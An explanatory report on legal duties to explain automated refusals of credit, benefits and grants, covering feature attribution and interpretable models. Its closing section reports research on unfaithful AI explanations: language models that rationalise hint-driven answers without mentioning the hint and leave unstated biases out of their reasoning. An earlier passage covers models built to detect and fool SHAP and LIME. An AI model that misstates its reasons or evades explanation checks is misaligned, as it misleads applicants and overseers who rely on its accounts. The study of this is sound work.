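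In *Public Service Board v Osmond* (1986), Australia's High Court refused to create a general duty to give reasons, holding that any such duty should come from Parliament. Osmond, a public servant in New South Wales, had applied unsuccessfully for a promotion, and the board that dismissed his appeal wouldn't say why. The federal Parliament had already created a duty to give reasons for many federal decisions. Under a 1977 statute on judicial review, a person with grounds to seek review can demand a written statement of the factual findings, the evidence and the reasons.

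Automation could weaken that right. In *Pintarich* (2018), a tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a man's tax debt. Two of three federal judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive it, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding. An agency might use the same reasoning against a rejected applicant, arguing that if nobody thought about the refusal, there was no decision to explain. Some Australian statutes prevent this by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

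### European rules on automated decisions

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons, but by its terms it binds only the EU's institutions and agencies. The European Commission, for example, would have to give reasons to a company it turned down for a grant. A national benefits office is bound mainly by its own country's administrative law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more broadly. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, legislation permits it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, these include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Article 15 also lets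 people request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The SCHUFA judgment applied these rules to decisive credit scores but didn't settle how much a credit agency must disclose. That question came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

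The court ruled that a credit agency can't comply by simply handing over a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every computing step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the rejected applicant to use. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For the tenant, that could mean a sentence explaining that without the £600, the system would have accepted her.

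The words "actually applied" are the most important part of the ruling for systems that write their own explanations, because they come closer than *Porter* to legally requiring a faithful explanation.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that secrecy can limit what an applicant sees, but the company can't decide that itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU found that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR.

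The GDPR has two large gaps for rejected applicants. It protects only individuals, so the Institute of Dental Surgery could not have used it to learn about its rating. And Article 22 doesn't apply if a person makes a genuine decision with the software's help, although they may have relied heavily on a score. Britain has since changed its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more solely automated decisions but still lets people obtain information about them, make their case, get human intervention and contest the result.

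### When the AI Act starts to apply

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, applies to some decisions that Article 22 does not cover. It applies when someone takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, even if an official makes the final choice. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or individuals' creditworthiness, but not systems that rank research proposals. A person who thinks such a decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. She can't use Article 86 where other EU law already gives her the same right.

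The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face the right to an explanation still took effect in August 2026.

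A lender could dispute that by arguing that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, when the rule in Section 1 that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk takes effect. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to. Even if she is right, she may not know to ask for an explanation, because the amendment postponed Section 3, which contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved.

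As amended, the Act applies to a high-risk system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. But a bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could argue that it never has to give an Article 86 explanation, which would leave its customers to rely on the GDPR.

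### What Colorado kept

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the law never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, replaces it from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes how the new law drops the duties to manage risk and assess a system's impact but keeps notice, explanation and human review in some form.

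The new law applies when software materially influences a decision about matters such as lending, education or public benefits. An organisation using such software must tell people beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, with instructions for finding out what kinds of personal data the software used and where that data came from. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

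The biggest loss is the principal reason or reasons for the decision, which a rejected applicant would have received under the 2024 law. The 2026 text requires only a description of the decision and of the software's role. "We refused your application, and our software recommended this after reviewing your bank statement" might satisfy it without mentioning the £600. The law does mention the principal factors in its definition of meaningful human review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand those factors, must consider the original evidence and must not simply defer to the software. So the tenant might have to ask for a review before anyone looked at the £600 she needed to know about.

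Several exceptions narrow the duties further:

- Organisations can withhold trade secrets, provided they tell the applicant that they are withholding something.
- Nobody has to correct a score or prediction, as opposed to the data behind it.
- The law excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer, which Canada counts as partial automation.
- It also excludes fraud prevention, a common use of AI in benefits.

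A lender that sends the adverse action notice required by federal law needn't send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements. The duties apply to persons "doing business in Colorado", and the text doesn't make clear whether that includes a state agency running its own benefits system.

Applicants can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the violation first. He must also write rules by 1 January 2027 that clarify what the refusal notice contains, and these could restore some of what the legislature left out. His office issued an interim draft in October. The office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for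 the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber wants at least a year's delay after the final rules appear, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups have asked for stronger rules. California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but many systems may fall outside them because they apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*.

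### One blocked application in eleven legal systems

Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and colleagues writing in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* predict how these duties would apply to the same case under the law of ten countries and the EU. A restaurant owner applies online for a €5,000 payment for businesses that lost money during the Covid pandemic. After she fills in the form, the platform notifies her that she is not eligible and blocks the application without identifying the condition she failed. The responsible office tells her only that the block counts as a formal refusal.

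None of them thinks that using an algorithm protects the refusal from court review, and most think it would make little difference whether the program followed fixed rules or used machine learning. But Mrs Ratatouille's chances of getting an explanation, and of getting the money, vary widely.

In France she would win on procedural grounds. An agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must state this in the decision, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without that statement has been void. If she asks, the agency must also tell her which data it processed, the parameters and, where relevant, the weights it applied to her case. The French contributor concludes that if an agency can't explain a machine-learning system, it can use that system only to support a human decision.

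German law also requires reasons here. Courts read its exception for automated decisions narrowly, and the reasons for this refusal aren't obvious. Yet the agency can still supply them during the appeal or even in court, which is much more generous to the agency than *Chenery*. The judges then decide whether she qualifies. They order the payment if she does, and otherwise the refusal stands despite the missing reasons. People without lawyers may not realize that merely asking the office why it refused doesn't count as an appeal.

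In a similar Dutch case, a man applying for Covid support in Amsterdam got a message that his housing costs were too low, and the form wouldn't let him continue. The authority argued that his screenshot of the message was not a decision he could challenge. In 2022 the district court held that it was, because the message had the effect of refusing him and gave a reason. The Australian judges in *Pintarich* reached the opposite conclusion because they looked for a person's mental process, whereas the Dutch court looked at the message's effect on the applicant.

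Italy's highest administrative court has gone furthest in describing what an agency must disclose about a program. In two 2019 judgments, it held that citizens and judges must be able to know the rule an algorithm applies, and that the agency must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. This approach suits programs with written rules, but the Italian contributor considers machine learning an unsolved problem because there may be no rule that anyone can translate.

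In Britain, she could argue both that the refusal was irrational and that fairness required reasons. Her position would be weakest in the United States, although *Goldberg* was decided there. She would have to show a concrete injury before a federal court would hear her, and the American contributors cite a man whose case failed on this requirement in 2021. He blamed a computer error at the tax authority for the loss of his pandemic stimulus payment.

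For someone who qualifies, the German approach may be more useful than the French one, since a court that checks her eligibility can order payment, while voiding the refusal under French law may only send her back to the same agency. But French law gives the agency a stronger motive to disclose its use of an algorithm from the start, which helps the many people who never go to court. A German agency risks little by leaving its reasons out of its letters if it can supply them later.

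### Public and private funders

Private foundations have few of these duties. In the United States, the Constitution's due process rules bind only the government and those acting for it, and a private body doesn't act for the government just because it receives public money. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it dismissed staff, even though at least 90 percent of its budget came from public funds. A charity that hands out public grants could therefore owe applicants nothing under the Constitution, unless the government controls its decisions or has delegated its own duties to the charity. English courts look more at whether a body performs a public function, which makes it easier for applicants to argue that a private funder owes them these duties.

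Data protection law partly closes the gap in Europe. If a German foundation lets software reject a student's application for a large scholarship, the GDPR applies as it would to a bank, provided the loss affects the student significantly enough. That protection doesn't apply if a member of staff genuinely decides, or if the applicant is a laboratory or a charity. These rules don't match the moral case for explanations very well. A foundation that asks for a twenty-page proposal and rejects it after a person has read the software's summary may have no legal duty to explain, while a phone company has to explain why it refused a contract worth €10 a month.

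| Source of the duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | Government bodies | People with a claim of entitlement | Notice with reasons, and a chance to respond |
| US Administrative Procedure Act, s. 555(e) | Federal agencies | People whose written applications they deny | A brief statement of grounds |
| US credit law | Lenders | Credit applicants | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to them |
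| English common law | Public bodies, where fairness requires it | The person affected | Intelligible reasons on the main issues |
| Canada's Directive | Federal departments | People denied a benefit or service | A meaningful explanation, including the principal factors for all but the lowest-impact systems |
| Australia's 1977 judicial review statute | Many federal decision-makers | People with grounds to seek review who ask | Written findings, evidence and reasons |
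| EU Charter, Article 41 | EU institutions and agencies | Applicants to them | Reasons |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Any organisation making significant, solely automated decisions | Individuals | An explanation of the procedure actually applied (on request), and safeguards such as human intervention |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Users of listed high-risk systems, including for benefits and credit | Individuals who ask | The system's role and the main elements of the decision; start date open to dispute |
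| Colorado, from January 2027 | Organisations doing business in the state | Consumers refused in listed fields | A description of the decision and the software's role, data correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| No general rule | Private foundations | Grant applicants | Usually nothing, unless data protection law or the foundation's own terms apply |

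## How does a lender turn a credit score into reasons for refusal?

In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give reasons for refusals. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted refused applicants to be able to improve their credit or correct a mistake. The details are in Regulation B and its official commentary, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains. Part of the commentary covers how to get reasons from a points-based score, and lenders now have to apply it to models that don't work by adding up points.

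### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The CFPB regulation *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires this adverse action notice either to give specific reasons or to tell the applicant that she can get them by asking within 60 days. The reasons must include the principal ones, and it isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or its qualifying score. For businesses with revenues above $1 million, the lender has to give written reasons only if they ask in writing.

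The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal factor because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the notice has to list "age of automobile", even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. This in effect requires a faithful explanation, much as the CJEU did when it told credit agencies to explain the procedure they had actually applied.

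The reasons also have to come from the stage that she failed:

- If the scoring system refused her, the lender must choose from the factors it scored.
- If she passed the scoring and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.
- If her score fell in a grey band and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.
- If a fixed rule refused her automatically, for example because she had been bankrupt, the lender must disclose that factor.

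When a lender uses a score bought from a credit bureau, a second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose that score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Those factors don't replace the lender's own reasons, so one letter may contain two different lists.

Regulation B doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. An applicant can probably guess what is wrong with her length of residence, but "type of occupation", one of the reasons on a sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, doesn't tell her whether the lender objects to seasonal work, low pay or her particular trade. Vredenburgh's proposal that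 decision-makers should say why a factor is relevant goes well beyond what American lenders have to do.

### One scorecard, two main reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. One applicant gets 60 points for payment history, 50 for her debt ratio (her debts compared with her income) and 70 for the length of her credit history. Her total is 180, so the lender refuses her.

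All three factors contributed to the total, and none is obviously "the" reason. The commentary describes two ways to choose. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average.

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
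|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| Debt ratio | 50 | 75 | 25 | 70 | 20 |
| Length of history | 70 | 62 | None (8 points better) | 75 | 5 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 22 | 235 | 55 |

Her main problem is her debt ratio under the first comparison and her payment history under the second. The CFPB accepts both methods and any other that produces substantially similar results to either.

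The answers differ because people who barely pass have poor payment histories too. They average 65 points for payment history, compared with 90 for applicants in general, and pass because their debts are low. She therefore stands out from them for her debts, but from applicants in general for paying late. Both answers are true, and the lender need not say in the notice which comparison it made.

The choice of method does limited harm with three factors, since a lender could list both problems in either order. It matters more on a scorecard with 20 factors, where two lenders could give the same person the same score but send her letters with few reasons in common. The commentary also doesn't require lenders to explain their choice of method, so a lender could pick the one that produces less awkward reasons.

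### Dividing a machine-learned score

A scorecard's score is easy to divide among its inputs because the points add up. Many machine-learned models don't work that way. A common type combines hundreds of small decision trees, and the effect of one input can depend on the others. Late payments might lower the score a little for someone with few debts and a lot for someone with many. Late payments then have no fixed number of points that the lender can compare with an average.

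Lenders can use feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs after the model has produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, is based on game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to share a group of players' winnings according to what each had contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this to machine learning. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score is the winnings.

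For an input *i*, the Shapley value is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The last bracket is how much the score changes when the analyst switches input *i* from its reference value to the applicant's. The sum covers every possible *S*, and the first bracket weights each change by the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering. The result is the average change from switching input *i*, across every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

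Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a model that uses only payment history and debt ratio. A typical applicant scores 235, and the refused applicant again scores 180. The analyst also runs the model on the two mixtures of these applicants, each with one applicant's payment history and the other's debt ratio.

| Inputs switched to her values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 235 |
| Payment history only | 215 |
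| Debt ratio only | 225 |
| Both | 180 |

If payment history is counted first, it lowers her score by 20 points, and debt ratio then lowers it by another 35. If debt ratio is counted first, it lowers her score by 10 points, and payment history then lowers it by another 45. The Shapley value for payment history is the average of −20 and −45, which is −32.5. For debt ratio, it is the average of −10 and −35, which is −22.5. Together they account for the whole 55-point gap, and payment history is the main reason.

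Separately, the two problems would have lowered her score by only 30 points in total. The other 25 points come from having both at once, and the method assigns half of them to each input. Shapley proved that only his division meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that an input which never changes anything gets zero. These conditions are sensible for dividing money, but whether they also identify the "principal reasons" for a refusal is a legal question, and the commentary doesn't mention Shapley values.

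The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so SHAP software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts specific to the type of model.

### Choosing the reference group

In practice, the analyst compares the applicant with a group of people and averages the results. The choice of group has the same effect as it does on the scorecard. When a score is the sum of the points for each factor, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for it minus the group's average. On the three-factor scorecard, SHAP gives −5, −25 and +8 when the reference group is people just above the pass mark, and −30, −20 and −5 when it is all applicants. These results match the first table, so each of the commentary's methods is a Shapley calculation with a different reference group.

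A lender that uses SHAP therefore has a reasonable argument that its method is substantially similar to an approved one, provided it compares applicants with one of those two groups. Analysts often use a sample of the model's training data for the comparison instead. For a loan model, that sample usually consists of past borrowers, because refused applicants have no repayment record. Past borrowers are better off than applicants as a whole, and most scored well above the cutoff, so they don't match either group in the commentary.

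### Inputs that move together

Attribution becomes less reliable when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model receives each applicant's income and postcode but uses only income. Half the applicants have high incomes, live in the north of the city and score 240. The other half have low incomes, live in the south and score 180. The average score is 210, so a low-income applicant from the south scores 30 points below average.

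To find out what her postcode contributed, the analyst has to decide what to assume about her income when only her postcode is known. The analyst can draw an income at random from all applicants, in which case postcode makes no difference and income gets all 30 points. Or the analyst can draw from people with her postcode, all of whom have low incomes. Learning her postcode alone then lowers the expected score by 30 points, and the Shapley calculation gives 15 points to each input.

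The second answer may interest someone studying the city, but it would be wrong in a refusal letter. Reasons based on a scoring system must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and this one gave no weight to postcode. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) favour the first option for explaining a lender's model.

That option, however, tests the model on people who don't exist. It would combine this applicant's low income with a northern postcode, or a 20-year-old's age with a 25-year credit history. The training data included no such people, so the model's scores for them may mean little. A dishonest lender could also exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial combinations that LIME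 and SHAP create. The tools then often attributed the decisions to harmless inputs.

Correlated inputs can also keep the most important reason off the list. Suppose a model has six slightly different measures of late payment, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days overdue. Each lowers an applicant's score by 6 points, or 36 in all. Four unrelated inputs lower it by 7 points each. If the lender lists the four largest, late payment won't appear, even though it lowered her score more than the four listed reasons combined. The lender can prevent this by grouping similar inputs before ranking them, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together.

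### When attribution methods disagree

One alternative to SHAP is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME and SHAP can give different answers even when both work properly. Suppose a model deducts 25 points from any applicant whose debts exceed 40 percent of her income, and one applicant's debts are at 60 percent. Changing that figure to 55 or 65 percent would not affect her score, so a version of LIME that uses only close copies would give her debts almost no importance. SHAP would attribute 25 points to them if everyone in the reference group had debts below 40 percent.

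In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on several data sets. They checked whether the methods chose the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the score. The methods often disagreed. The researchers also interviewed data scientists, who commonly ran into such conflicts at work and had no principled way to resolve them, so some used the method they liked best.

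These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, just as the two scorecard methods can differ and both be accurate. But because they can disagree, a lender can't defend a reason merely by showing that a respected tool produced it. In a note to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which it has since withdrawn, the CFPB said that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

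Lenders can partly check their reasons with a version of the erasure test, comparing the effect of changing the factor they plan to name with the effect of changing a randomly chosen one. In the two-input example, giving the applicant a typical payment history raises her score from 180 to 225, and giving her a typical debt ratio raises it to 215. Both factors pass the test, and their effects rank in the same order as their Shapley values. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and Stanford researchers ran tests of this kind on commercial and open-source tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools identified inputs related to a model's refusals, but none was best at everything, and the results depended partly on how people used the tools.

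These methods all assume a fixed list of inputs. They are harder to apply when a language model reads a whole application, because the inputs are then thousands of words that mean little on their own.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders should avoid the problem by not using opaque models for loan decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere. If it did, the lender could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

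People can read some models directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. Additive models are also readable but more flexible. They give each input its own curve, so the penalty for debt can rise slowly at first and then steeply. The score is the sum of the values read off the curves, so anyone with the graphs can see, without approximation, how each fact about an applicant affected her score.

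Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, interpretable models can predict as well as opaque ones when each input has a clear meaning, as it does in most loan applications. Part of the argument is that many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, and if there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin accepts that finding a simple model can take more computing and expertise than training an opaque one.

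A competition in 2018 gave this view some support. FICO, the company behind America's best-known credit scores, released data on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit and invited teams to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable additive model that was about as accurate as the opaque models the team tried.

Wider comparisons have produced mixed results. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of loan data, and several of the more complex methods beat logistic regression, the standard technique behind traditional scorecards. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict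 trade-off between accuracy and readability. But complex models could pull ahead again. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables predicted better than earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 cases.

Small differences in accuracy can still matter to a large lender. If an opaque model reduced defaults from 5 to 4.9 percent of 100,000 loans, it would prevent 100 defaults, and at $5,000 each the lender would save $500,000. A more accurate model might also approve some people whom a simpler one would wrongly refuse. Public data sets can't show how large the difference is for a particular bank, but the bank can measure it by training an opaque model and a readable one on its own records and comparing them on later loans. If the readable model does about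 as well, the bank has little reason to use the opaque one and then estimate why it refused someone.

A lender that uses a readable model doesn't have to approximate its reasons, but it still has to choose which comparison to use. The three-factor scorecard is about as readable as a model can be, and it still produced two different main reasons, depending on the comparison. The lender could avoid choosing by sending the applicant her points on every factor along with the pass mark, but Regulation B doesn't require that.

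### The student lender with a drop-down menu

Even when a lender's model yields accurate reasons, the refusal letter can fail to state them. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about how it assessed borrowers, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). Alleged discrimination was a large part of the case, but the state also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate. Earnest denied all the allegations.

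The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons for the notice from a drop-down menu. It also alleges that the menu at various times left out some of the educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the type of degree, the school's rank and its former students' average default rate, and that employees picked another reason when the real one wasn't on the menu.

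Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes this model failed to produce a specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without being able to see how it had reached that result.

Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with factors and weights that people had chosen, so the problem with the drop-down menu wasn't that AI is hard to explain. Staff could have looked up an applicant's points and still had no accurate reason to select. Regulation B already prohibits lenders from ticking the closest reason on a list if it wasn't the factor they used. Under the CFPB's comments on the regulation's sample forms, they have to add the real reason.

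In its settlement, Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure it uses interpretable models for credit decisions and to make it possible to check every reason on every notice. It must also keep each application's inputs and the model's prediction, because nobody could check a reason later without them. The settlement doesn't define "interpretable", so it's unclear whether a complex model explained using SHAP would qualify. It binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations.

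### The law at the end of 2026

The CFPB explained in two circulars how Regulation B applies to AI. In 2022, it took the position that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Nor would "purchasing history" if the lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of the kinds of shops she used.

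The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The circulars had never bound lenders. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from ECOA, the regulation and its commentary, which contain no exception for complicated models.

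The withdrawal still helps lenders in borderline cases. A lender that writes "purchasing history" no longer has to argue against the CFPB's published view that the phrase is too vague, and it may expect less scrutiny from the agency. But state attorneys general can also act, as Massachusetts did two months after the withdrawal, and ECOA lets applicants sue.

A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. The amendments left the rules on refusal notices alone, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group. But they removed disparate-impact liability. Under that standard, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as Black applicants, unless the practice met a legitimate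 business need that no less harmful practice could meet equally well. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never before rejected disparate-impact liability in the regulation's nearly 50 years.

This affects what applicants can do with an accurate reason. Suppose a lender tells a graduate that it refused her because of the default rate at her college. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of this factor penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and treated that as a violation of ECOA. Under the amended regulation, the lender still has to disclose the factor, but she can no longer challenge it for its effects alone. She would have to show intentional discrimination, for instance that the lender chose the factor as a proxy for race. The CFPB accepted that some consumers might face reduced legal protections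 or greater barriers to credit, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

She may have other options. The NCLC points out that courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading of the statute, that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and that states such as Massachusetts and New York have strong lending laws. Opponents have also asked federal courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued first, in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers followed on 29 October. Neither lawsuit is about the notices, so lenders will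 still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons whichever side wins.

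## Do language models report the real reasons for their decisions?

Unlike a credit scorecard, a language model can write its own explanation of a decision. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before or alongside the answer, and a funder can also ask for an explanation afterwards. If these accounts gave the model's real reasons, a funder could copy them into its refusal letters and satisfy courts that want to know which procedure it "actually applied".

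Experiments suggest that a language model's explanation of its decision usually conveys something about the main factors but can leave out influences that changed the result. A reader can't tell from the text when this has happened.

### Changing one fact

Nobody can look up the true cause of a language model's decision, so researchers test its explanations by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the basic test. A researcher changes a single factor, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. The explanation should mention the factor if changing it changed the decision, and leave it out otherwise.

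An explanation fails this test if it omits a factor that influenced the answer or cites one that didn't. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of explanation incomplete and the second unsound.

| | The explanation cites the fact | The explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the fact changes the decision | Passes | Incomplete |
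| Changing the fact makes no difference | Unsound | Passes |

In the rent case, an explanation that gave the tenant's rent as the reason would be unsound, because the rent made no difference, and incomplete, because it would leave out her sister's £600. Researchers can look for unsound explanations with a version of the erasure test. *Position* (2026) describes changing whatever was presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checking whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implied.

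A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so running each version once is often not enough. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 30 responses to every version of a question. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses made the mistake. The original names had misled the model, although they don't affect what the code does.

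### Early tests with planted hints

The first well-known experiments planted a hint in a quiz question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models rationalised answers that the hint had influenced and didn't mention the hint. Researchers have since tried many other kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or black squares that mark the correct option.

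Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut the chain of thought short or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stayed the same, the model had not needed the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that reasoning seemed to become less faithful as models grew larger. The review also describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20 percent of cases.

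Real funding applications don't contain planted hints, and such hints influence newer models less often. These experiments showed that a model's explanation can omit a factor that decided its answer, but they didn't measure how often this happens when a model assesses a loan.

### Influences that loan explanations leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closer to the question. They gave seven models three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student to university. They were looking for "unverbalized biases", by which they mean factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that it doesn't cite as reasons in its chain of thought. A bias in this sense may be fair or unfair. The procedure was largely automatic:

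1. A language model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggested attributes that might matter, such as religion or formal writing. It didn't see any of the tested model's decisions.
2. For each attribute, a language model wrote paired versions of the applications, one with the attribute and one without. Another model acted as a judge and threw out attributes whose paired versions differed in other ways too.
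3. The tested model decided both versions.
4. The researchers took the pairs in which it had accepted one version and rejected the other, and tested whether these flips favoured one side.
5. Another model read the reasoning in the flipped pairs. If the tested model had cited the attribute in more than 30 percent of them, the researchers dropped it from the list of hidden influences.

Step 4 uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If *b* pairs flip in favour of one version and *c* in favour of the other, the test statistic is:

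χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

An attribute that makes no difference should produce roughly equal numbers of flips in each direction. With 60 flips one way and 40 the other, the statistic is 400/100 = 4, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven just under 5 percent of the time. Because the researchers tested many attributes, they required much stronger evidence for each one.

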